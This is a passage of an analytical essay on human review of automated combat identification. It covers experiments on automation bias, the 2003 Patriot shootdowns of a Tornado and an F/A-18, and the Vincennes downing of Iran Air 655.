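The main drawback of joint training is that people may no longer be able to inspect what passes between the stages. If a chain goes straight from radar data to a recommendation, nobody can correct a wrong identity or substitute true identities in a test. Engineers can require a jointly trained chain to display tracks and labels, but its recommendation may depend partly on other signals, so correcting a displayed label might not change the recommendation. Joint training also needs many examples of good final decisions, and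 air defence has few real engagements to learn from. Engineers can train a separate aircraft classifier on ordinary air traffic.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a task into separate stages can improve accuracy overall, even though errors pass from one stage to the next. On the 214 requests in Zhang and colleagues' final test, their two-stage chain was right 67 percent of the time, while a version that searched the whole dashboard in one step was right 26 percent of the time. Splitting the task also helped several other models, but not all. Cropping the dashboard to one chart probably gave the second stage a larger and clearer picture, which would explain part of the gain. The one-step version was not a jointly trained two-stage chain, so the result does not show whether it is better to train the stages jointly or separately.

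Engineers can also keep the stages separate but train each one on the output of the stage before it. Zhang and colleagues trained their second stage only on perfectly cut-out charts, so it never learned to handle the imperfect ones it later received. An air-defence ranking stage could train on tracks that contain real swaps and gaps, but it would need retraining whenever a new radar or tracker changed the kinds of mistakes in those tracks.

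## Experiments on people who check automated identifications

A person who reviews a machine's output can err by accepting a wrong output or overturning a right one. The review lowers the error rate only if the person corrects more outputs than they make wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can cause errors of commission, such as shooting at an ally whom the machine has labelled hostile, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an enemy because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice.

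### Correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 pictures of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The automated aid they tested was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The students were wrong 27 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right.

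The students therefore gave the right answer in 73 percent of the cases that the aid got wrong. But a good aid is right far more often than it is wrong, so the errors that people add can outnumber those they remove. If the two error rates were the same at every level of reliability, the results would be:

| Aid's accuracy | Errors by the aid alone | Errors by a person with the aid |
|---|---|---|
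| 60% | 40% | 18.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.4% |

On these figures, the human check improves accuracy if the aid is less than about 85 percent accurate and reduces it if the aid is more accurate. This threshold depends on the task. An expert who rarely overturned a correct answer could improve the results of a much more accurate aid.

The total number of errors is also a less useful measure when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the earlier air picture of 10,000 tracks, the first stage flagged about 5 hostile tracks and 100 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these alarms and made mistakes at the students' rates, they would approve about 4.3 of the hostile tracks and 27 of the harmless ones, raising precision from 4.7 to about 14 percent. This would spare 73 harmless aircraft, but most of the approved targets would still be harmless. An independent second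 stage with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would approve one of the 100 harmless tracks.

### Shooting with and without an aid

Researchers need to know how well people do without an aid to judge what it adds. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, had 30 volunteers guard a fixed position in a modified video game. In each round, 10 friendly and 10 enemy soldiers walked past one at a time. The soldiers differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. The volunteers shot more than 80 percent of the enemy soldiers, but also 15 to 25 percent of the friendly ones.

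In most rounds, two soldiers on one side had a feature that normally belonged to the other. When two enemies wore the friendly uniform or carried the friendly rifle, the volunteers shot fewer enemies than in the final round, in which every soldier had the usual features. Bryant and Smith interpret their measure of response bias as showing that people became more willing to shoot in these rounds. But under their formula, positive scores indicate reluctance to shoot, which also fits the smaller number of enemies shot. The uniform or rifle probably just misled the volunteers. Software that relied on the same features could make the same mistakes, so a person looking at the same picture would be a poor check on it.

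In a later experiment, Bryant and Smith gave 24 volunteers two aids in turn (*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, 2011). One was an IFF device on the rifle that showed a blue light if the target was a friend. The other was a hand-held map with a blue dot for every friendly soldier. The volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was clearly better.

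A second group of 24 used the map with a 10-second delay. They shot significantly more friends than with an up-to-date map, even when the experimenters told them about the delay. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 metres in that time, so a friend could appear where the map showed nobody. A user who knows about the delay still doesn't know which way the friend has gone. According to Bryant and Smith, the tracking systems of the time typically lagged by several minutes.

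### Identifying aircraft with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people respond to a recommendation. Participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice attempts, each participant judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and parts of the picture were hidden.

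After most answers, participants received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could then change their answers, and did so 23 percent of the time.

When given AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits.

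The experiment shows how willing people were to defer, but not whether they deferred too much. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time. The participants didn't know this. They had identified only 53 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested.

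In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time during practice, against 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of civilians switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. These estimates adjust for factors such as practice accuracy and background in AI.

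These figures probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer. They are based on 870 cases, close to the number of easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, so they appear to include people who had already given the same wrong answer as the AI. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed roughly 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the civilians'.

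The same problem affects another result. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the 45 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those had correct advice. The rejections would therefore have to include nearly every round with correct advice, even those in which the person had agreed with the AI from the start, so the figure isn't a usable estimate of how often people reject good advice.

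The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. A checker who sensibly pays attention to test results can still be misled by them, as can happen when the tests used clean data.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers from a single course. The researchers also wrote the recommendations in advance, so no AI model identified the aircraft. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a current AI model that can explain its answer and argue for it.

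### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an automated aid that organised relevant information with aids that recommended choices. Participants chose which of their units should engage which enemy. When an aid that was right 80 percent of the time made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only supplied information.

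*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance when it worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

To check a recommendation that comes without evidence, a person has to spend time gathering the evidence again. If they receive the evidence, they have to weigh it before acting and may notice that something doesn't fit.

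Whether a recommending or an informing aid is better overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose people with a recommending aid decide correctly 98 percent of the time when the aid is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. With an informing aid, the figures are 94 and 75 percent. If each aid is right 95 percent of the time, people make errors in 4.4 percent of cases with the recommending aid and 7 percent with the informing aid. But they accept twice as many of the recommending aid's mistakes, 2.5 percent of all cases against 1.25. If those are the mistakes that lead to attacks on friendly aircraft, the informing aid could be safer despite its higher total error rate.

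The final operator in Roux and van Vuuren's air-defence design receives both an air picture and a list of proposed engagements. If time is short, the operator may look only at the list.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. This is called the low-prevalence effect. When people find nothing in nearly every search, they tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting a find.

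In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how often people miss targets as targets become rarer, using an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

If a person checking a chain missed wrong identifications at the same rates, the results for 1,000 objects would be:

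| Chain's error rate | Errors reaching the checker | Share missed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Improving the chain still reduces the errors that remain, but by less than a designer might expect. Cutting its error rate from 10 to 1 percent removes 90 percent of its errors, but only about 81 percent of those that get past the checker. A designer who measured the checker's performance on the old chain would expect 1.6 errors to remain, when 3 would.

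Research on automation bias has reached similar conclusions. People have little reason to keep checking an aid that never seems to fail. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Whether real or false alarms are rarer depends on which stage's output a person checks. In the 10,000-track example, someone reviewing the first stage's alarms would see about 20 false alarms for every hostile track, and might dismiss the hostile one out of habit. After an independent second stage, five of every six alarms would be real, and the danger would be approving the false one.

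The size of the effect also depends on the task. In simple searches, some misses are hasty keystrokes that people notice immediately, and letting them correct their last answer removes many of these misses. Allowing corrections helps less when the target is hard to see. A wrong identity on a smooth track may be even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen looks out of place.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

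*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian research project that looked for ways to help people rely on an aid to the right degree. The aid was a simulated rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with IFF for aircraft, the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published the first of these experiments in 2009. To measure whether participants relied on the device too much or too little, they calculated how ready an ideal participant would be to shoot, given the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties for each outcome, and compared this with how ready the participants actually were. The calculation resembles Ralston's cutoff for declaring an aircraft hostile.

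Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability from experience and were often wrong. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. When the experimenters told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways of displaying the device's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when a single display combined its answer with its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

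These results are consistent with the experiment with the delayed map, in which a warning failed to help. If people know that silence indicates an enemy 80 percent of the time, they can work out how readily to shoot. Knowing that a map is 10 seconds old gives them no such probability for the soldier in front of them.

A reliability figure also has to match the proportion of enemies where it is used. A figure measured when half the soldiers were enemies would be far too high where nearly everyone is friendly.

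*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that telling people how well their trust matched an automated aid's performance did not help them use the aid more accurately, but making the aid more transparent did. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

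### Judging before seeing the advice

Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the cadets both did this. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to verify the machine's answers independently.

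There is also a statistical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose a person is right 77 percent of the time, like the cadets in practice, an aid is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the only possible answers are friend and enemy, they will agree on the wrong answer for 2.3 percent of aircraft and disagree about 28.4 percent. Every disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, and a third source of evidence could settle which.

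The drawback is that the person and the aid would often disagree, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the aid would be right. With no time to investigate further, siding with the aid every time would give the best results, so the person's judgement would change nothing. Judging first is therefore most useful when people are good at the task themselves and can delay the decision while someone investigates.

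A person who has seen the label "hostile" may look for evidence that supports it. They would then agree with the aid more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the aid was right. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of a checkpoint's quality unless someone later establishes who was right.

### Volunteers and trained crews

Most of these participants were students, members of the public or staff at a research laboratory. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants experienced the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. The difference between cadets and civilians in Kahn and colleagues' study also suggests that results from one group may not apply to the other.

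Trained personnel can have these problems too. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes an experiment in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected performance. The test was closer to combat than a video game is, but 12 soldiers are too few to estimate how often a trained force would make such mistakes.

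The tasks differ from air defence in ways that could make people look better or worse. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, half the soldiers were enemies, and the volunteers knew that there were roughly as many friends as enemies. If volunteers who shot 80 percent of enemies and 20 percent of friends behaved the same way when only one soldier in 100 was an enemy, about 96 percent of the people they shot would be friends, though they would probably be more cautious if they knew enemies were rare. In another experiment in the Canadian project, 28 army reservists were marginally more likely to mistake a friend or neutral for an enemy after instructions that warned of a general threat.

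Leaving civilians out of an experiment also makes an aid look better. If everyone is either a friend or an enemy, anyone missing from an up-to-date map of friends must be an enemy. Bryant (2012), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, notes that earlier tests of such maps had left out civilians, whose presence could make the maps less useful. Air-defence crews face the same difficulty with airliners, which don't answer military IFF.

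A laboratory session usually lasts minutes or hours, but a crew may use the same system for months. Experience could teach operators where the system tends to fail, or make them stop checking because it has always been right. Crew members also work together, follow standing orders and answer to commanders, so an operator may approve a recommendation because the procedure calls for it. A test of individual judgement can't reveal this. Hesitating over a real missile could also get a crew killed, whereas a volunteer loses a few points at most.

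Errors of omission have received less attention in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure them, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. In an air-defence chain, a person who sees only the objects the software has flagged cannot catch an attacker it missed. To measure these errors, researchers would need to show participants the whole air picture, including hostile aircraft the software had missed, and record how many of those they found.

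## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the radar tracks. In both cases, the crew believed it was firing at a missile.

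The label "missile" also determined what the crews were allowed to do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew could therefore fire on an aircraft mislabeled as a missile even if nobody had decided whose side it was on.

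Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which an operator can only veto it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the manufacturer told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is denser and more ambiguous. The Army first advised crews not to use automatic mode, but they turned it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it.

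### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the second one.

A Patriot battery detected and tracked the Tornado. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for one coming straight towards them. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry found that they should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq.

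The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground staff had found the transponder working before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission.

Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could query Mode 4, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading them would have made no difference.

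The software also used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for recognising a missile. If the crew treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as two separate reasons to fire, they were counting the same evidence twice. The missing reply was also weak evidence, because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war. If it failed on only 1 percent of the war's 41,000 or so coalition flights, about 410 friendly flights would not have replied.

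The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. With a minute, the crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but 10 seconds left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol.

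The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. If the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. In its summary, the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the interceptor but doesn't say whether the battery was in automatic mode.

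US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that describing such an accident as a chain of failures misses part of the problem, because parts can be dangerous together even when each works as designed. In this case the transponder failed, but the software applied its criteria correctly and the crew obeyed their rules. Planners had routed the Tornado without considering where the Patriot batteries were. McCarthy concludes that crews need another way to identify aircraft when the main one fails.

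### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq as he flew back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports what Central Command disclosed 20 months later.

One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the aircraft's path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. According to Central Command, these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

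The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because both used Patriot radars and software, so whatever misled one could easily have misled the other. Central Command's summary doesn't explain why the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the Washington Post's report doesn't give an IFF result for the aircraft.

In Hawley's 2017 account, the system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, and investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. In this version, the first error was a false detection, whereas Central Command and Hawley's own 2007 report describe the misclassification of a real aircraft. If the 2017 account is right, a working transponder might not have helped, because a reply from the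 aircraft's true position might not have matched the false track.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests how a real aircraft could produce a false missile track. When two Patriot radars watch the same aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse. A radar calculates distance from an echo's return time, so an echo that arrives 0.1 milliseconds late makes the object look about 15 kilometres further away. An aircraft 20 kilometres away at an altitude of 10 kilometres would then also appear as an object 35 kilometres away at an altitude of 17.5 kilometres. Postol calculated that the false object's altitude, speed and descent could closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

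As the title indicates, this is a guess, and Postol had to estimate where the batteries were. Some evidence supports interference as a cause. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes an Army account of the war that reported electronic signals interfering with each other and possibly contributing to the F/A-18's loss. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that the system sometimes displayed nonexistent missiles and sometimes identified US aircraft as missiles.

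### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, or flights by single aircraft, and nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. Patriot crews therefore engaged 11 targets, two of them friendly aircraft. How rare the two errors seem depends on what they are divided by:

| Compared with | Number | Rate of wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
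| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Observations, if 5 batteries saw each sortie | 205,000 | 1 in 102,500 |
| Observations, if 60 batteries saw each sortie | 2,460,000 | 1 in 1,230,000 |

The average risk to a pilot was 1 in 20,500 per flight. A commander who wants to know how often Patriot fired at the right kind of target needs its precision, which was 9 in 11, or 82 percent. Because there were so few missiles among so many aircraft, a precision of 99 percent would have required no more than one wrongful engagement in about 450,000 sorties.

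The Defense Science Board notes that many batteries could observe the same aircraft, and puts the possible observations in the millions. That is close to the last row of the table, which is an upper limit if each battery counts once per flight. The batteries were spread over eight countries, so most could not have seen most flights. If the rate of wrongful engagement was 1 in 102,500 observations, a trial that showed one battery 10,000 friendly aircraft would have had only about a 9 percent chance of producing one.

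Two events are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If such errors occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700. The rate probably wasn't constant, since commanders changed the procedures after the first shootdown.

These figures describe the whole chain, including the crews. The software may have labelled many more aircraft as missiles without anyone firing at them. A count of those cases would show how many of the software's errors the crews caught, but the public accounts of the war do not include one.

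### The order that removed the check

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to ready status.

When the false missile track appeared on 2 April, the tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system engaged the track as soon as a launcher was ready. The director either didn't know the batteries were in that mode or had forgotten.

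In automatic mode, once the order to prepare the launchers was given, the system would fire unless somebody stopped it within moments, and nobody had to confirm that the track was a hostile missile. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers but left the decision to fire to an operator, though Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles.

Central Command's account suggests a different weakness. If the command centre deliberately ordered the launch, people did review the target before firing, but they reached the wrong conclusion because the batteries' reports agreed. A separate firing command would not have prevented that. The reviewers would have needed evidence from outside the Patriot batteries, such as a track from a radar aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but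 Central Command's summary gave no details, so the violation could fit either account.

Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board found the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Missing information and misplaced trust

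The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems could not reliably exchange data or match each other's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. The full report is classified, and the public summary says there is often too little data to determine the exact causes.

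Hawley puts more weight on how the Army prepared its crews. He reported in 2007 that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives two public examples. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, and an April 2002 exercise included simulated engagements of friendly forces.

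According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had made the Army complacent. It cut training, put inexperienced people in key positions and taught routine drills more than judgement. An Army board called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the Army's air defence school, found that crews knew little about the settings loaded into the system or how these affected the battle. It also found that Patriot sites hadn't told each other about anomalies, such as seeing false missiles.

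The two explanations overlap, since the Defense Science Board also criticises training that taught operators to trust the software. They differ on what would have helped most. In the Tornado case, a more sceptical Patriot crew would still have had an incoming missile symbol, no IFF reply and no direct link to headquarters. Their best option would have been to wait, at the risk of being hit. Better information would have made it easier to hold fire safely. In the F/A-18 case, the crews were in contact with each other, but this reinforced their mistake.

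Hawley's account has some credibility because he warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. But crews from the same force, with similar training, also carried out the nine successful missile engagements. Unlike the experiments in which researchers varied people's trust in an aid, the shootdowns can't show how often better-trained crews would have acted differently.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that when the military buys software, contractors often develop it with little input from the people who will use it, so design decisions made decades earlier can contribute to an accident. Patriot's broad missile criteria and inherited automatic mode fit this argument. The later checks still mattered, since an IFF reply would have saved the Tornado despite the software's design.

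### Why the Army wanted automation

The same automation helped Patriot do its main job. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as successes. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

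Patriot's record of nine out of nine counts only the missiles it engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the Army's account of the war. Of the 14 that Patriot didn't engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. There was no official explanation for the other nine, though at least three may have been heading for places where they posed no threat. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

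Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7 missile. Despite his criticism, Hawley argues that people can't control every step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available, and that a large simultaneous attack could overwhelm them. He supports high levels of automation in those conditions, provided crews have the expertise to know when to doubt it.

One compromise is to automate the response to missiles and have people decide about aircraft, but the choice of procedure then depends on the software classifying each object correctly. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the faster procedure applies and people have less time to notice the mistake.

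### Changes after the shootdowns

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the war. Hawley points out that such approval often takes too long against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction therefore did no visible harm, and the absence of further shootdowns is weak evidence of how well it would work under attack. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

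The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control. After the RAF inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Those two measures could have revealed the fault before the aircraft reached the Patriot battery. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

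By December 2004, the US Army had added satellite radios at battalion level and changed the software that classifies objects and correlates tracks. It later tested a larger software update together with a new battalion centre meant to give decision-makers a better air picture. Hawley reported in 2007 that wrongful engagements of friendly aircraft, lost connections and wrongly correlated tracks were still "all-too-frequent" in that test, though he gave no rates. The crews had also been poorly trained for the test, so it doesn't show how well the new equipment would have worked with properly trained crews.

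By 2017, Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Similar errors still appeared in tests of new software, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they hadn't practised.

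## Shootdowns involving faulty tracks and missing identification

In 2003, Patriot crews fired at aircraft that their system had labelled as missiles. Three other shootdowns began instead with an identity that came from another aircraft, a track that appeared in the wrong place, or a friendly aircraft that had no identity on the screen. People decided to fire each time. Official investigators later worked out what the crews had known, which stage had gone wrong and which checks could have caught the error.

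### Iran Air 655 and another aircraft's reply

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Its Aegis system could track and display many aircraft at once, but the crew had to judge what type each aircraft was.

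The first error was to link an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft. Iranian military aircraft could reply in Mode II, a military mode, while the Airbus replied only in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. The operator who queried the Airbus set the equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The operator had to move this setting, called a range gate, by hand to follow the aircraft, but it stayed near the airport as the Airbus flew away. The ship picked up a Mode II reply, and the crew labelled the Airbus an F-14. The reply most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office.

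The officer coordinating the ship's air defence accepted the label even though the aircraft was also sending a civilian reply, because Iranian military aircraft used both modes. To check, the officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. The schedule was evidence from outside the chain and could have exposed the mistake, but the failed search seemed to confirm the label. The captain, Will Rogers, heard that an F-14 was heading for his ship.

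The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued that the F-14 label made little difference. Without it, the aircraft would have kept its earlier label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The lack of a Mode II reply would not have cleared it either, because Iranian fighters that threatened US ships in April 1988 had sent no IFF replies.

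Crowe was right that a missing reply proves little, but his argument holds only if the crew would have been just as reluctant to consider an airliner had nobody told them the aircraft was a fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else questioned the F-14 label. Labeling the track "unidentified" would at least have left the question open.

The crew also took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. The Vincennes broadcast seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, but none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers use. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that the pilot could have mistaken all but one of the warnings as meant for someone else. Another ship sent that one, 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired. An innocent pilot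 could easily have failed to answer, so the silence was weak evidence.

### One track number, two aircraft

The Vincennes shared its tracks over a data link with the frigate USS Sides. At first, each ship had its own number for the Airbus. The computers then correctly recognised that both tracks belonged to one aircraft and kept the Sides's number. That freed the other number, which the system gave to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier over the Gulf of Oman:

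| | Airbus, climbing | Navy jet, descending |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tracks merged | 4474 on the Vincennes, 4131 on the Sides | Another number or none |
| After the tracks merged | 4131 on both ships | Another number or none |
| After the system reused the old number | 4131 on both ships | 4474 |

Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and, according to Cox, was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, but the Airbus was climbing at about 360 knots.

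Track correlation had worked, and the data under each number were accurate. Of the standard measures for a shared air picture, only continuity would have shown a problem, because the Airbus's number changed. The danger arose because a person was still using the Airbus's old number after the computer had given it to another aircraft.

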